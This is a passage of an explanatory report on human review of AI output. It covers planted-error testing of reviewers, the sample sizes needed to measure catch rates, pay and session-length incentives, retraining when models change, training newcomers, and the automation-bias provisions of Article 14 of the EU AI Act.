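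Laboratory experiments give better evidence on whether planted targets help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary task, one display in ten contained a T. For half of the students, the researchers also mixed in 50 displays that always contained a T and gave feedback after each. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did in a block without the extra displays, and they did not raise more false alarms. In a later experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, and planted targets mainly helped them find whichever letter was planted more often. The last experiment suggests that the benefit comes from seeing targets more often, and that feedback by itself adds little.

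In other experiments, showing people more targets also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether one reader who also saw many planted targets would do better than two readers who saw none. Students searched for letters or for blurred discs that looked a little like tumours. With planted targets, they found more of the real ones but raised more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling targets from non-targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these too led to more false alarms. But Chen and Howe cite two studies, one of baggage screeners and one of people who check cervical cell samples, in which such bursts did make professionals better at telling targets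 from non-targets.

These experiments also used far more planted targets than an employer could realistically use. Becker and colleagues planted two Ts for every real one, and Chen and Howe needed about 70 planted images for every 100 ordinary ones. An airport that adds false threats to 3% of its bags gets useful scores with little extra work, but this may not make threats seem common enough to change how people search. Real bombs are so rare, though, that even 3% is an enormous increase, and nobody has compared otherwise similar checkpoints with and without false threats.

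### What 100 planted errors can show

Suppose a company plants 100 errors in a year's work and its reviewers catch 70. The 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 60% to 79%. The next year they catch 65 out of 100, which is five points lower. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 8, so the company can't tell whether its reviewers got worse, stayed the same or improved.

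To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 65%, the company would need about 1,400 planted errors in each year. For a fall from 70% to 50%, about 90 a year would be enough. With 100 planted errors a year, a team that lost five points annually could decline for four years, from 70% to 50%, before the company had a good chance of noticing by comparing the first and last years.

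These figures hold only if each error has the same chance of being caught, independently of the others. If a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses, the uncertainty is larger, unless the same people take the test each year. The errors also have to be equally difficult each year for the results to be comparable.

Scoring individual reviewers reliably takes many planted errors per person. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed an average of 125 false threats per officer to compare officers roughly, and 214 to decide fairly who needs more training. These numbers rose as more officers scored close to the maximum, because the scores no longer separated good officers from very good ones. The QE4PE translation experiment planted 13 errors in about 6,800 words. At that density, 100 errors would take some 52,000 words, perhaps a few weeks' work for one translator, and 1,400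 would take over 700,000 words, which would only be practical for a team.

An employer probably needs two sets of planted errors. Errors for practice should change whenever the machine's own errors do. Errors for measuring skill should come from a fixed collection that reviewers haven't seen. Otherwise, a reviewer's score could change just because the errors were harder or easier to catch.

### Pay and time for checking

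Clients often pay for post-editing by the word, at a lower rate than for translation. For example, a translator who earns 10 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour makes €30 an hour. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word, the translator has to finish 600 words an hour to earn the same. If comparing the text carefully with the source allows only 450, they earn €22.50 an hour, and the easiest way to make up the difference is to check less. In Yamada's study, students rated the effort of correcting neural machine translation at 79% of that of translating from scratch, so half the translation rate would have paid them less for the same effort.

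MEDLINE's contract indexers had a similar incentive, since the library paid them by the article. But we don't know how much the method of payment affects the catch rate, because nobody seems to have randomly assigned reviewers to hourly or per-item pay and counted the errors they missed.

Paying by the hour would remove the incentive to rush, though employers would have to accept that a reviewer may spend an hour on a text and change nothing. Paying for each correction would be worse than paying by the word, because it rewards unneeded edits. Some airports reward or penalise security officers according to their scores on planted false threats. A similar scheme for reviewers would at least reward catching errors, but with too few planted errors it would mostly reward luck, and it would give reviewers a reason to learn what planted errors look like.

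Session length matters as well as pay. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which airport officers' detection of false threats began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Detection fell by only about 2% at first, then more steeply. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers moved to another position after about 20 minutes. Programmers can't switch to other work that often, but a company could limit how many AI-written changes one person approves in a day, and count review time towards its productivity targets.

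### Retraining when the machine changes

Before a company switches to a new version of an AI model, it could run both versions on the same sample of work, have experts list how the errors differ, and let reviewers practise on examples. The supplier would also need to tell the company when the model changes, because an online service can change without any visible sign. The main cost is paying the experts, and with new models arriving every few months, a full comparison each time may be too expensive. The company could instead test reviewers on a small sample of the new version's errors to see whether they need retraining.

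The evidence for retraining reviewers when a system changes is mostly indirect. The change from statistical to neural translation made some of post-editors' knowledge about errors outdated, and Becker and colleagues found that frequent exposure to one target did little to help people detect another. Nobody appears to have measured whether retrained reviewers catch more of a new version's errors than reviewers who aren't retrained.

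Retraining could also make reviewers look too narrowly. In an eye-tracking study, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets drew people's eyes towards objects with similar features. A post-editor who has just practised on wrong idioms might therefore notice idioms first and check numbers less carefully. The practice material should include some errors outside the list, especially omissions.

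### A supply of trained newcomers

If a machine does all the routine work, beginners lose the tasks their predecessors learned from. An employer can keep some of those tasks for them. A trainee could index articles or translate texts unaided for the first months, compare the results with an expert's version, and only then start to correct machine output. A team of 20 that loses two people a year and takes three years to train a replacement needs six trainees at any time, or more if some drop out. Until they are trained, the machine may do the same work better and far more cheaply. A company also has little reason to pay for the training if a competitor can hire the people it has trained, so professional bodies or public institutions may have to share the cost.

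Falling demand for translators makes it harder to maintain a supply of competent reviewers. In a 2024 survby the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The respondents were members who chose to answer, many of them probably literary translators, so the figures may not apply to people who post-edit manuals. They also don't show how many translators left the profession. But people choosing a career are likely to notice such figures, and if fewer of them become translators, companies will have fewer experienced reviewers to hire in ten years.

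We don't know whether beginners need to work unaided before they use AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later got better results than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists didn't get worse after a period with AI either, but each had done at least 100 examinations before the study, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer after the AI was removed. Their later unaided results also came an average of 17 months after their first ones, and ordinary experience should have made the doctors better in that time.

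These studies are some evidence that a tool that points things out on a screen doesn't stop people from learning to spot them. A tool that writes the whole translation or program might have a different effect, because beginners who use it don't practise writing their own. Ordinary translation training seemed to help Lesznyák's students correct machine output, but the study had no group that had learned only by post-editing.

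### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it ("automation bias" in the Act). A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

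Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most software that catalogues books, translates manuals or writes code falls outside the high-risk category.

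The law sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. When a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, much of the law's effect depends on whether knowing about automation bias helps people resist it.

Knowing that a program has drawbacks doesn't seem to be enough to stop people relying on it too much. In their reply, Budzyń and co-authors cite experiments published in 2023 by Kunar and Watson, in which people searched mammograms for cancers with help from a program that was sometimes wrong. Telling them beforehand about the program's drawbacks made no difference. A stronger warning, with more explicit instructions, did make them rely on it less when it was wrong. That is encouraging, but the effect of such a warning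 may wear off over months of routine work.

People also find it hard to correct for an influence they don't notice. In QE4PE, for example, hardly any translators thought the highlights had influenced their editing, although the Italians who saw them edited far more than those who didn't. A general warning could also make people distrust everything equally, so they would make more unnecessary edits without getting better at finding errors. If they saw examples of the system's actual mistakes, they would know where to look.

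A company might satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a short course on automation bias. It could find out whether the course had helped by testing its overseers with planted errors before and after.
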